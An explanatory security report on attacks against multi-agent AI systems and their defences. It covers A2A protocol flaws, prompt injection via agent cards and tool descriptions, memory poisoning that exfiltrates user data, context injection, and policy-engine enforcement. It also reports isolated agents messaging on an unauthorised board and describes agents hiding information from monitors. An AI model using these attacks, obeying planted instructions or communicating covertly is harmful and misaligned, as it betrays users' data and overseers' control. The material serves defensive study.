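Over five runs, A2ABreak produced 17 candidate vulnerabilities. An automated check tested whether each attack could be reconstructed from the state machine, whether a fully compliant attacker could carry it out, and whether a rule prevented it. The check eliminated one candidate. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules already prevented them. They confirmed 11 of the 15 distinct candidates, a precision of 73.3%.

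Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision and recall, and at this precision, a score of 84.6% requires 100% recall. Nobody has a complete list of A2A's design flaws to measure recall against, so the score isn't evidence that A2ABreak found them all.

For comparison, the researchers gave the specification to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and simply asked it for attacks. Two runs produced nine candidates, all of which failed the checks, mostly because the specification already prohibited some step. A2ABreak uses the same model for its hardest steps, which suggests that the state machine made the difference. The comparison would be fairer if the plain prompt had been run five times, as A2ABreak was.

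For three findings, Lotfi and colleagues wrote formal models, which are precise descriptions that software can search for violations. In each model, the attack succeeded despite A2A's existing protections, and the proposed fix prevented it. They did not attack any running agents.

### The eleven findings

| Stage | Finding | What can go wrong | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | An agent advertises skills it does not have | Spoofing |
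| Discovery | Gap in trust for signing keys | A client accepts a signature made with the wrong party's key | Spoofing |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | One client adds a task to another's conversation | Information disclosure, tampering |
| Task execution | Leakage after revocation | A client keeps receiving updates after losing access | Information disclosure |
| Task execution | Gap in the integrity of output chunks | A client receives altered or incomplete output that arrives in pieces | Tampering |
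| Task execution | Concurrent access | The situation changes between a check and the action that relies on it | Tampering, elevation of privilege |
| Task execution | Unverified notification address | An agent sends task updates to an address that nobody has checked | Denial of service, information disclosure |
| Interruption | Widened authorisation scope | An agent obtains more authority than it should have | Elevation of privilege |
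| Interruption | Identity loss over several hops | Agents further down a chain cannot tell who made the original request | Spoofing, information disclosure |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents wait for one another in a loop | Denial of service |
| Interruption | No timeout | An interrupted task waits forever | Denial of service |

Lotfi and colleagues reported no findings for authentication or termination. The lack of authentication findings is weak evidence of safety, because they assumed that the parties had already set up secure connections correctly. They also didn't classify any finding as repudiation, although losing the identity of the original requester would make it hard to establish later who had asked for what.

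### Claiming a skill

Each skill on an agent's card has an ID, a name, a description and some tags. The agent's publisher writes all of them, and A2A provides no way to check whether they are true. A dishonest company could publish a card that describes its agent as an expert in pricing, even though the agent has no pricing data. If the intake agent chose it and sent the supplier's confidential quote, the company could keep the quote and return an invented price without breaking any rule of the protocol.

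Clients have no independent confirmation that an agent has the skill it claims. Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign a statement linking a skill to a specific agent and signing key for a limited period. Clients would have to check this statement before sending a sensitive task. They would also have to get the third party's key from a list they already trust, because an attacker could put any key on its own card.

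Before a third party could test an agent's skills, someone would have to decide what each skill means. Ghumare notes that A2A gives skills names, tags and examples but no defined meaning. A tester could check whether a pricing agent came within 5% of actual sale prices for pumps, but could hardly check whether it "provides market insight". Even a well-tested agent might change its model the next day or treat one customer dishonestly. Lotfi and colleagues accept that their proposal does not cover an agent's behaviour while it runs.

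### What a signature proves

A2A already lets publishers sign their cards. The publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, then uses a private key to compute a signature from it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the card and that its content hasn't changed since.

A signature protects well against an attack that Ghumare describes, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. But the client has to check that the card was signed with the expected key. If it accepts whatever key the card points to, the attacker can sign the copy with their own key.

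A signature shows that the signer stands behind the card, but it can't show that the claims on the card are true. A dishonest pricing company can sign a false description of its own agent, and the signature will still be valid. Ghumare advises checking the signature and then deciding separately whether to delegate work to the organisation that holds the key.

### Manipulated cards

Besides listing false skills, a card can carry a prompt injection in its description, which goes straight into the client agent's language model. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) identifies ten types of manipulation.

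| Attacker's aim | Type | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Influence selection | Indirect injection | Puts instructions to the client agent in the card |
| Influence selection | Ranking manipulation | Uses exaggerated or unsupported claims to get chosen |
| Influence selection | Evaluator manipulation | Tries to persuade an automated checker to approve the card |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | Advertises skills that differ from what the agent does |
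| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill chaining | Lists skills that look harmless separately but are dangerous together |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Out-of-context skills | Lists skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with lookalike or unusual characters |
| Evade detection | Context pollution | Buries an instruction in a large amount of harmless text |
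| Evade detection | URL pivot | Sends the client to an unintended address |
| Evade detection | Metadata gaps | Omits or contradicts information that a checker needs |

A bad address on an agent's card can send a question to the wrong company, and it could also make a client send requests to machines inside its own company's network, which outsiders can't normally reach. amit-raut reported in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection* that version 0.3.25 of A2A's official Python toolkit, from before A2A 1.0, allowed this second attack because it used the address on a card without checking it.

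Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people labelled each card independently and agreed on 300. After discussing the rest, they classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis agent, and its marketing text included an instruction for other agents to recommend that agent first.

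This is a small sample of publicly available cards and may not represent the cards that companies exchange privately. The labels describe only the cards' contents, so an agent with an honest-looking card could still steal data, and some of the suspicious cards may just be enthusiastic advertising.

### Checking cards automatically

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a validator called SECCARD that checks a card before the client agent uses it. It first confirms that the card has the required structure. Fixed rules then score the card for warning signs such as hidden characters, suspicious addresses and unsupported boasts. Finally, a separate language model judges the text. The model has no tools or memory, so a malicious card can't make it do anything except return the wrong verdict.

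The researchers tested nine models as the judge on three sets of cards. The first set was the 310 real cards. The second had ten altered versions of each of 60 benign real cards, one for every type of manipulation. The third had 260 malicious or suspicious cards written by a language model. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Real cards: bad cards caught | Real cards: benign cards flagged | Altered cards caught | Unaltered originals flagged | Generated cards caught |
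|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

The choice of judge matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every bad card in the real set but also flagged nearly half of the benign ones, which would make it useless for automatic decisions. Even GPT-5.5 flagged 14 benign cards along with the 25 bad ones it caught, so more than a third of its warnings were false. The tests on altered and generated cards were stricter in one way, because a judge got no credit for calling a malicious card merely suspicious.

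As a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged 25.9% of the 282 benign cards but only 5.0% of the 60 unaltered originals, even though the originals were a random sample of those 282 cards. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the paper gives no other explanation. A company considering such a validator should plan for the higher rate until it has tested the validator on its own cards.

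These results cover only the language model judge, so they don't show how well SECCARD's layers work together. They measure whether the judge recognises a manipulated card, not whether the card would have fooled a client agent. The attackers also didn't adapt, and someone who could test a card against the judge repeatedly might find wording that gets through.

### Entering another client's conversation

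Cross-client context injection can happen after discovery and authentication have succeeded. Suppose the pricing agent also serves one of the purchasing company's competitors. The purchasing company has spent a week discussing pumps with the pricing agent, which keeps the conversation under one context ID. The competitor logs in with its own valid credentials but sends a question with the purchasing company's context ID.

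The A2A specification lets a client start a new task in an existing context by supplying the context's ID. If the message also includes a task ID, the agent must check that the task belongs to that context. The agent doesn't have to check that the context belongs to the client. The pricing agent could therefore answer the competitor using what it remembers about the purchasing company's quotes. It could also remember what the competitor wrote and use that in its next answer to the purchasing company.

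A2A protects tasks better than contexts. In the Cloud Security Alliance's early description of A2A, the client sends a task ID with its first request, but in version 1.0 the server generates the ID. The server must also restrict each task to clients with permission to see it. Lotfi and colleagues found no equivalent requirement for contexts.

The competitor still needs to know the context ID. Guessing a long random one is practically impossible, but IDs can leak through logs or other agents in the conversation, and not all of them are random. One team, writing on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, builds context IDs from the names of the application, user and session because A2A has no standard place to say who is asking. The team controls the agents at both ends and warns others to consider this before copying the design. Such IDs could be easier to guess, so a server that accepts them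 has even more reason to check who is using them.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that servers record which client created each context and refuse all other clients unless the owner has given them access. Servers can do this under the current version of A2A, but programmers don't always implement it. amit-raut also reported that the official Python toolkit accepted context IDs without checking ownership, and rated the problem's severity 8.6 out of 10.

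Lotfi and colleagues reported the findings they consider most severe, context injection and identity loss over several hops, to A2A's maintainers, along with proposed fixes. They say the project's Technical Steering Committee has replied and is working with them to address both problems in the specification. Until the specification changes, companies need to check context ownership themselves, or ask the operators of outside agents whether they check it.

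### How an instruction gains authority

The pricing agent could do more harm with an instruction than with a false price. Suppose it replies that the quote is fair and adds that the supplier has a new bank account. The pricing agent can't contact the payment agent, but the intake agent can. If the intake agent includes the new account in the task it gives the payment agent, the payment agent may send the money there.

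As with the travel company's false account number, the outside company's answer can lose its provenance as it passes between agents. The intake agent's model rewrites the answer as part of a task, and the payment agent, whose job is to carry out tasks, treats the company's claim as a request from the intake agent.

This can work even if no agent inside the company is malicious. Yang and colleagues note that an input that is safe at entry can become harmful when later interactions give it more authority. A filter on the intake agent might reasonably let through a comment about a bank account, since the intake agent can't make payments.

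A2A's message format can make the confusion worse. Each message has the role "user" or "agent". In the specification's examples, the client's messages have the role "user", though the client may itself be an agent. If the payment agent's software passes that role unchanged to its language model, the model could treat the intake agent's text as a request from a person.

The company could attach a provenance label to each message, using the fields that A2A provides for extra information. But if the label is part of an optional extension that the receiving agent doesn't support, the specification recommends that the agent ignore the extension and carry on. The label would then have no effect, possibly without anyone noticing. The company should mark the extension as required in the payment agent's card, so that the payment agent has to refuse clients that don't declare support for it.

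The intake agent's own text is harder to label because, once its model has read an email, a price and a supplier record, nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced a particular sentence. The cautious approach is to label everything the model then writes as coming from outside. But the intake agent's job is to read outside text, so almost every task it sends would carry that label, and the payment agent would have to refuse those tasks or ignore the label.

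A better approach is to send less text. The task could contain only an invoice number, and ordinary code could look up the amount and the account. The pricing agent's comment about a new account could not then enter the task. The company would still have to protect the records that the code reads.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this general kind on commercial software. WorkOS's *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem* describes two from 2025. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, inserted hidden instructions between the client's legitimate requests and the server's responses in an A2A session. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a compromised GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, could write malicious instructions into the configuration files of Claude Code, another coding agent. When Claude Code next started, it loaded the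 files and ran the attacker's code. These demonstrations do not show how often criminals use such attacks.

### Channels missing from the diagram

In Rehberger's demonstration, the two coding agents could influence each other because they ran on the same computer and one could write a file that the other read. They exchanged no messages, and a data-flow diagram of their intended communication would have had no arrow between them.

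Agents may also find such channels without an outside attacker. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents that were supposed to be isolated in an OpenAI security evaluation had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board in July.

An analyst can look for these channels by listing everything that two agents can both reach, including files, calendars, logs and websites where they can post. If one agent can write to any of these and the other can read it, the diagram needs an arrow, even if nobody intends the agents to use it. The company can then remove the access or monitor it. Yang and colleagues point out that a defence can only support claims about the interactions it can observe, so a monitor that reads A2A messages would miss anything the agents exchange through a shared folder.

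Agents can communicate secretly even over a declared channel. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two compromised agents hide information in a valid message that looks harmless to an observer. The purchasing company might ask a second outside agent to confirm every price from the first. If the two were secretly coordinating, their agreement would not be independent evidence that the price was fair.

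Limiting the format of messages makes this harder. If the pricing agent could return only a number and a currency, it would have no room for a comment about a bank account and very little for a hidden message, but it could still inflate the price.

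## Threats between agents and data

The intake agent can also influence the payment agent without sending it anything, by writing to the store that the payment agent reads. An agent that reads bad data may do something wrong in its current conversation or task, but one that writes bad data can mislead other agents weeks later, including agents that never dealt with the attacker.

### Reading text that contains instructions

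An attacker can hide an instruction in any text that reaches the model, not only in a supplier's email. If the intake agent searches the store for delivery terms, it may find a contract that the supplier wrote. If it uses a tool to look up a company's address, the result may include text from that company's website. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic failure as treating content that a tool returns as a trusted instruction.

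Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. The software that connects an agent to MCP servers requests a list of tools from each server so that the agent can choose among them. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li et al., 2025) explains that the software then puts every tool's name, description and required inputs into the model's prompt. The server's owner controls that text, and the model reads it even if it never uses the tool. A malicious description could include an instruction to attach a confidential file whenever the agent uses a different, legitimate tool. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

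MCP software normally asks the user for permission before running a tool. This helps less than it seems to, because a malicious tool's description has already influenced the model by then, and the user may be approving a different, legitimate tool.

### Reading data that the user may not see

Reads can expose data to people who aren't allowed to see it, even without an attacker. Suppose the company lets warehouse staff ask the intake agent about deliveries, and a worker asks why some pumps are late. The agent searches the store, finds a note that the supplier is close to bankruptcy, and includes this in its answer. The worker doesn't have permission to open that note, but the store checked the agent's permissions instead of the worker's, and the agent can read everything.

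The company could tell the agent not to reveal such notes, but then secrecy would depend on the model's judgement. It is safer for the store to check the worker's permissions and return only what the worker could open directly, so that the notes never reach the model. This applies David C's rule about privileges to an employee's question instead of a stranger's email.

For this to work, each request to the store has to identify the worker. Many MCP servers are not set up for that. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested servers on the public internet and found that 91.8% of those audited did not use OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access on a user's behalf. Some of them may use another kind of login or offer only public data, so the figure doesn't measure how many servers expose secrets. More worryingly, Padilla found 687 tools that let callers run commands on the server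 without any access controls.

### How a poisoned memory outlives its session

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) studies an attack on email assistants that keep memories between sessions. The attacker sends the user an email. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, text in the email leads the assistant to save an instruction to its memory without the user noticing. Weeks later, the user asks a tax question and mentions their income. The assistant's software retrieves the instruction, and the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker.

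The instruction first arrives in an email, which the developer may have marked as untrusted. It is more dangerous in later sessions because the software puts it in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers write their own instructions. Models readily follow instructions there, so defences designed for untrusted tool results no longer help.

An agent is vulnerable to this attack if it has a tool that reads untrusted text, a persistent memory and a tool that sends data out. The intake agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' emails, writes to the shared store and sends questions to the pricing agent.

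Security researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini, mostly in one-off cases that the companies then patched. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that last across sessions, but Das and colleagues have built one.

Das and colleagues simulated an email assistant and tried to steal financial, medical, legal, tax and identity details. A language model wrote the attack emails, eight variants at a time. Each variant ran against a practice version of the assistant, and another model scored the result and suggested improvements. The search stopped after a perfect score or 40 rounds. They then tried the best email on new cases, with 100 harmless sessions between the email and the sensitive question. They counted an attack as successful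 only if every personal detail in the user's message reached the attacker.

| How the assistant remembers | Successful attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Successful attacks, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps recent conversations in the prompt | 100% | 60% |
| Searches an index of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Keeps a list of facts | 85% | 15% |
| Has another model extract facts (Mem0) | 80% | 85% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% |

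Each figure comes from 60 runs covering only 20 different cases, so small differences mean little. The order of the harmless sessions also affected the results. Das and colleagues shuffled them 20 times for the assistant that keeps recent conversations in the prompt. Every attack succeeded in 14 of the orders, and far fewer did in the other six. The simulated attacker also knew how the assistant's prompt and memory worked, which a real attacker might have to learn by experimenting.

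### Retrieval indexes

A retrieval index lets an agent search a store by meaning. Software cuts the documents into pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the pieces closest in meaning to the question. Designers who feed these pieces straight to a model assume that relevant text is also safe. An attacker who wants to target people asking about tax only needs to get text about tax into the store.

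In the experiment, the index stored past conversations in 512-character pieces, and each question retrieved the eight best matches. The attack could work only if one of those pieces contained both the instruction and the condition for acting on it. It succeeded at least 80% of the time with both models. Emails tuned to fool GPT-5-mini also worked unchanged on the larger GPT-5 in 70% of runs.

In a company's document library, a poisoned document would have to compete with many more documents than in this index for a place in the results, but more people might be able to add one.

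The best protection was to control what entered the index. When Das and colleagues indexed only what the user had typed, successful attacks on Gemini fell from 85% to 5%. However, the assistant then recalled its own earlier suggestions only 25% of the time, down from 95%. They also tried limiting each indexed piece to 80 characters, which tends to separate an instruction from the words that trigger it. This still let 30% of attacks through, because a short enough instruction fits in one piece.

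The purchasing company can't limit its library to what employees type, but it could keep suppliers' documents in a separate index, record the source of every piece, and let the payment agent search only the company's own documents.

### Agent memory

An attacker who gets a record into an agent's memory benefits in every later session, because designers tend to assume that the memory contains only what the agent or its user wanted to keep.

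Having a model rewrite memories doesn't make them safe. Mem0, a popular memory system, uses a language model to reduce each exchange to short facts, then merges these with the facts it already has. The attack worked about as well against Mem0 as against the plain index. A user can read an explicit list of facts and delete a suspicious entry. Such a list was also much harder to exploit with GPT-5-mini, though not with Gemini.

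Das and colleagues also tried blocking all saves to memory for the rest of a session once the assistant had read untrusted text. This cut successful attacks to 5% or less with every type of memory. The block would be useless for the intake agent, whose job is to read suppliers' emails and save what it learns.

A poisoned memory can mislead every agent that reads it, so shared memory exposes more agents than private memory does. Suppose a supplier's email leads the intake agent to save a note that the supplier has a new bank account. The payment agent reads the note a month later. That agent never received the email, and the store lists the intake agent as the note's author. The policy engine reads the same store, so a false supplier status saved there could cause it to make a wrong decision.

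There is less evidence about shared memory than about private memory. Jing and colleagues cite the Trojan Hippo results to show that shared memory is risky, but the experiment tested one user's assistant, and Das and colleagues leave multi-agent memory to future work. An attack called MINJA is closer to the shared-memory case, because it lets an untrusted user plant records only by sending the agent queries. Chu gives its success rate for injecting records as 98.2%, but this doesn't measure how often those records later caused harm.

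The company could give each agent a private area and restrict which shared fields it can change. The intake agent could then update delivery dates but not bank accounts. Each record should also list its original source and the agent that saved it. If an email turns out to be malicious, the company can find everything that came from it.

### Tool servers

A company that connects an agent to someone else's MCP server assumes that the server does what its tool descriptions claim and will keep doing so.

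Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 open-source MCP servers to see how often such problems occur. They kept the 583 with at least ten GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and scanned a random sample of 83 for tool poisoning. The scanner worked on 73 of them and flagged possible poisoning in four (5.5%). With a sample this small, the true share among the popular servers could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The abstract's claim that 5.5% of servers exhibit tool poisoning is therefore too definite.

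The scanner checks tools' descriptions, not their code, so it would miss a harmful tool with a harmless-sounding description. While setting up the scans, Hasan and colleagues noticed a server for Apple's Notes app that the scanner hadn't flagged, even though it required access to the user's entire disk.

Reviews also go out of date. Padilla found that 41.6% of confirmed servers had disappeared by the next measurement, within three days. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, examines servers that change silently and describes the instability of the whole ecosystem as "structural".

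The company can save a digital fingerprint of each tool description it approves and block the tool if the description changes. This won't detect a server that changes its behaviour but keeps the same description. For a tool that handles supplier records, the company would do better to run its own copy of the server, so that the code changes only when the company installs an update.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found that private data leaked in 78.9% of 484 tests of attacks that used tools and other outside content. This figure doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because private data also leaked in more than two-thirds of the runs without an attacker. The attacks may therefore have caused few of the leaks in the 484 tests.

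### Leaks behind a safe answer

The more important result from El Yagoubi and colleagues is that private data leaked even without an attacker. They wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 private facts but needed only three. For example, an agent booking a medical appointment needs the patient's name but not the diagnosis. Two experts in each field judged which facts were necessary.

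El Yagoubi and colleagues tested five models on each task, both as a single agent and as a pair in which one agent coordinated and the other did the work. They counted a leak whenever a private fact that wasn't needed for the task appeared in the final answer, in a message between the agents or in their shared memory.

| Where private facts leaked | Single agent | Pair of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
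| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The pairs would seem better at protecting privacy if you read only their final answers. In 41.7% of all runs, the pair leaked something internally but gave a clean final answer. The abstract gives this figure as 41.7% of violations, which understates the problem, because about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere had a clean final answer.

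Here, "leak" includes unnecessary sharing between the company's own agents, even if no outsider sees the data. For example, the intake agent leaks data if it sends the payment agent a supplier's whole file when an invoice number would do. This increases what an attacker could get by compromising the payment agent or reading its logs. Data sent to outside tools are a more immediate problem. In a smaller test of 100 tasks per model, the agents gave outside tools unnecessary private data in 62% to 86% of tasks.

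El Yagoubi and colleagues tested five models from 2024, and newer ones may leak less. The five already differed widely, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaking private facts between agents in 28.1% of runs and Mistral Large in 96.2%. Attackers made little difference, as messages leaked in 69.3% of runs with no attacker and 66.3% with the strongest attacker. A separate test of four agent frameworks found a lower rate, 28% to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks, but the similar rates with and without an attacker undermine that explanation.

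Filtering the final answer doesn't stop leaks inside the system. In one test, a filter cut leaks in the answer from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter for messages and memory, which reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because the filter blocked facts the agents needed to share.

That filter had a list of every private fact and knew which ones each task required. A company would have to write such lists itself, which is manageable for routine payments but much harder for an agent that answers many kinds of questions. Searching for exact text wouldn't be enough either. Of the 226 leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted by type, 184 paraphrased the private fact instead of repeating it.

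### Permitted facts that reveal a secret

An agent can also disclose a secret it has never read, because someone may be able to work out the secret by combining several pieces of information they are allowed to see. Compositional privacy is the problem of protecting such secrets.

Suppose the company has promised supplier B to keep its pump price secret, but any employee's agent can read these three facts:

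- The company spent €94,000 on 400 pumps last quarter.
- Suppliers A and B delivered 200 pumps each.
- Supplier A's public price is €250 per pump, which the company paid.

Supplier A's pumps cost 200 × €250 = €50,000. That leaves €44,000 for supplier B's 200 pumps, or €220 each. None of the three facts includes B's price, and the agent has permission to read each one, so checking each read separately would reveal nothing wrong. The agent might do this calculation without anyone asking for B's price, for example while explaining why spending on pumps has fallen.

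Some secrets can be inferred only by combining several facts. In a system with several agents, each agent might know only one of those facts. The secret is then safe until the agents share a memory or send their facts to an agent that writes a summary.

The company could publish less precise figures. If it rounded spending to the nearest €10,000, the report would show €90,000, and B's price could be anything from €175 to €225. That hides the exact price but still reveals that B is cheaper than A. The company could instead keep the delivery figures away from agents that answer general questions, though those agents would then be less useful. In either case, someone has to notice that the combination is sensitive, and the company cannot control what supplier A publishes.

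### Labels that follow the data

Many of these countermeasures depend on knowing where data came from. Information-flow control makes this knowledge enforceable by attaching labels to data and having ordinary code block certain actions according to the label. Das and colleagues tested a version with two labels, tainted and untainted, and four rules:

1. A session starts untainted. It becomes tainted when the agent reads an untrusted source or retrieves a tainted memory.
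2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Anything the agent saves gets the session's current label.
4. The agent can't send data out during a tainted session.

This provably stops the attack. The agent saved the attacker's instruction after reading an untrusted email, so the instruction is tainted. It can't affect a later session unless the agent retrieves it, and retrieving it taints that session, so the software blocks the agent from sending anything. The proof doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it holds even if the model is completely fooled.

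A company could give each piece of data one label for trust and another for secrecy. When an agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people who may see both may see the result.

| Data | Trusted | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | No | Purchasing and finance |
| Company's internal budget | Yes | Finance |
| Agent's summary of both | No | Finance |

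With these labels, the software would let an agent show the summary to someone in finance. It would block a payment based on the summary, because the summary is untrusted, and stop the intake agent from sending it to the pricing agent, which is not a permitted reader.

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, also apply structural controls to how information moves through an agent. Das and colleagues argue that existing defences of this kind don't protect memory that lasts between sessions. Their own policy is meant to protect it.

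### What the labels cost

The two-label policy stopped every attack in the experiment, but it also prevented a lot of ordinary work. The table shows the Gemini-based assistant's average success rate across seven kinds of task when there was no attack.

| How the assistant remembers | Tasks completed without labels | Tasks completed with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Searches an index of past conversations | 99% | 71% |
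| Has another model extract facts (Mem0) | 94% | 65% |
| Keeps recent conversations in the prompt | 86% | 57% |
| Keeps a list of facts | 74% | 51% |

The average loss was spread unevenly across tasks. Two kinds of task that involved reading the inbox and sending a reply failed every time, while tasks that sent nothing were mostly unaffected. A third kind also involved both steps, so the policy should have blocked it too, but it still worked. The reason is unclear, though the test may not have enforced the rules exactly as Das and colleagues describe them.

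If the company applied the policy to payments, the purchasing system would stop. Nearly every supplier record would be tainted, as would nearly every task from the intake agent, and the payment agent couldn't pay after retrieving a tainted record.

The company therefore needs a way to remove a label, a step security engineers call endorsement. An employee could phone the supplier on a number already on file, confirm the bank account and mark that field as trusted. The endorsement should cover only the field the employee checked. It should require the employee's own login, because otherwise a fooled agent could endorse the attacker's data.

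### Where labels break

Labels on individual sentences are lost when a model summarises text, for the same reason that the intake agent's messages are hard to label. Das and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling the whole session.

A label also has to stay with the data wherever they go. Das and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover an agent that saves tainted content as untainted. This could happen by accident in the purchasing system. If the intake agent sends the payment agent a task without its label, the payment agent's session starts untainted. An employee who copies text from an email into a spreadsheet also removes the label.

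The software must also recognise every action that sends data out. These actions include emails, payments and, less obviously, searches, since an agent can disclose a secret in a query to an outside search tool. If the company treats searches as read-only, a tainted session could still leak data through them.

Labels would not protect supplier B's price even if they followed the data perfectly. Any employee's agent can read all three facts in that example, so the usual rule for combining labels would let it read the calculated price too. To protect the price, someone would have to add a rule for that combination of facts before an agent calculated the price.

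## Threats between agents and policy engines

A label on untrusted data prevents harm only if something blocks the action that the data would cause. In the purchasing system, the policy engine does this. An attacker who wants a payment has to bypass the engine, corrupt something it relies on, or find a harmful payment that its rules allow.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the payment agent receives a task to pay a pump supplier €4,000.

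1. The agent's model proposes a payment by choosing the payment tool and filling in the supplier, account and amount.
2. The enforcement point intercepts the call before it reaches the bank.
3. The policy engine gathers the facts its rules need, such as the supplier's status.
4. The policy engine applies the rules and decides.
5. The enforcement point releases the payment, blocks it, changes it or holds it for a person's approval.
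6. The system logs the decision.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called FORGE. In step 3, FORGE gathers facts about the proposed action, the verified identity of whoever is acting, and the earlier events that may have influenced the action. In step 4, a rule that denies the action overrides any rule that allows it. If no rule applies, FORGE uses a default that the company has chosen.

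*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype that can also attach a duty to a permission. For example, an agent may install software but must then notify the head of security. AgenticRei can't force the agent to send the notice, but it tracks the deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

AgenticRei's log records the rule that matched and a digital fingerprint of the policy, so an investigator can establish which rules were in force. The log contains the names of the facts but not their values, so the investigator may not be able to reconstruct the whole decision.

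### The reference monitor

Security engineers call a component that checks every action against a policy a reference monitor. The idea goes back to a 1972 study by James Anderson for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

- It is always invoked, so no action can avoid it.
- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it controls can't change it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

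Rules in an agent's prompt meet none of these requirements. Nothing forces the model to apply the rules, and an attacker's text reaches the same model and can change how it interprets them. Nobody knows how to verify a large language model.

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) at the data company Redpanda tested a system they had designed, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). OBPE sits between an agent and its tools and can edit both the agent's requests and the tools' responses. The researchers gave agents built on four models tasks in simulated versions of two business applications, Jira and ServiceNow. Some agents received no rules about handling data, some received six rules in their prompt, and some received the same six rules and worked through OBPE.

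| Share of trials | No rules | Rules in prompt | Rules in prompt and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value appeared in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Agent completed a forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The prompt made the agents more discreet in their answers, but they still read nearly as much protected data.

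In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) also found that putting their policy in the prompt helped only modestly. When they enforced the policy outside the model, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, 4% of attacks succeeded on a benchmark that includes finance, legal and coding tasks.

### Actions that avoid the check

FORGE adds its checks at particular places in the agent's software, such as the code that calls tools and common libraries for web requests. Palumbo and colleagues give no guarantee for actions that bypass those places, such as a program opening its own network connection. The payment agent could bypass the policy engine this way if it had the bank's password and a tool for running programs.

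Removing a tool from the agent's list doesn't close such a route, because the tool may still respond when the agent calls it. OBPE keeps the password for the data source on its own side of the boundary, so an agent that finds another route has nothing to log in with. The purchasing company could do the same with the bank's password.

Some tools are too general for a policy engine to check properly. A call to a payment tool states the recipient and amount, but a call to a tool that runs Python contains a whole program, and a rule would have to predict what that program does. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a policy engine for general-purpose assistants and acknowledge this limit. In their tests, they blocked the main tool for running Python.

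The agent's final answer is also hard to control, because the agent gives it without calling a tool. This matters if a person or another program acts on the answer.

### When the engine fails

The policy engine may crash or take too long to answer. The system fails open if the enforcement point then allows the action, and fails closed if it refuses. AgenticRei fails closed after any internal error, timeout or missing rule. OBPE also refuses the action if it can't identify the agent, load the policy or evaluate it.

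If the purchasing system failed open, an attacker could overload the policy engine and then request a payment. If it failed closed, the same attack would stop all payments, which is disruptive but usually easier to fix.

A system can also fail open while everything appears to work. FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a logic language that treats any fact it can't establish as false. Suppose the company writes a rule that refuses payments to suspended suppliers and allows all others. If a supplier's status is missing, the engine treats the supplier as not suspended and allows the payment. A rule that allows payments only to suppliers marked as approved would refuse that payment.

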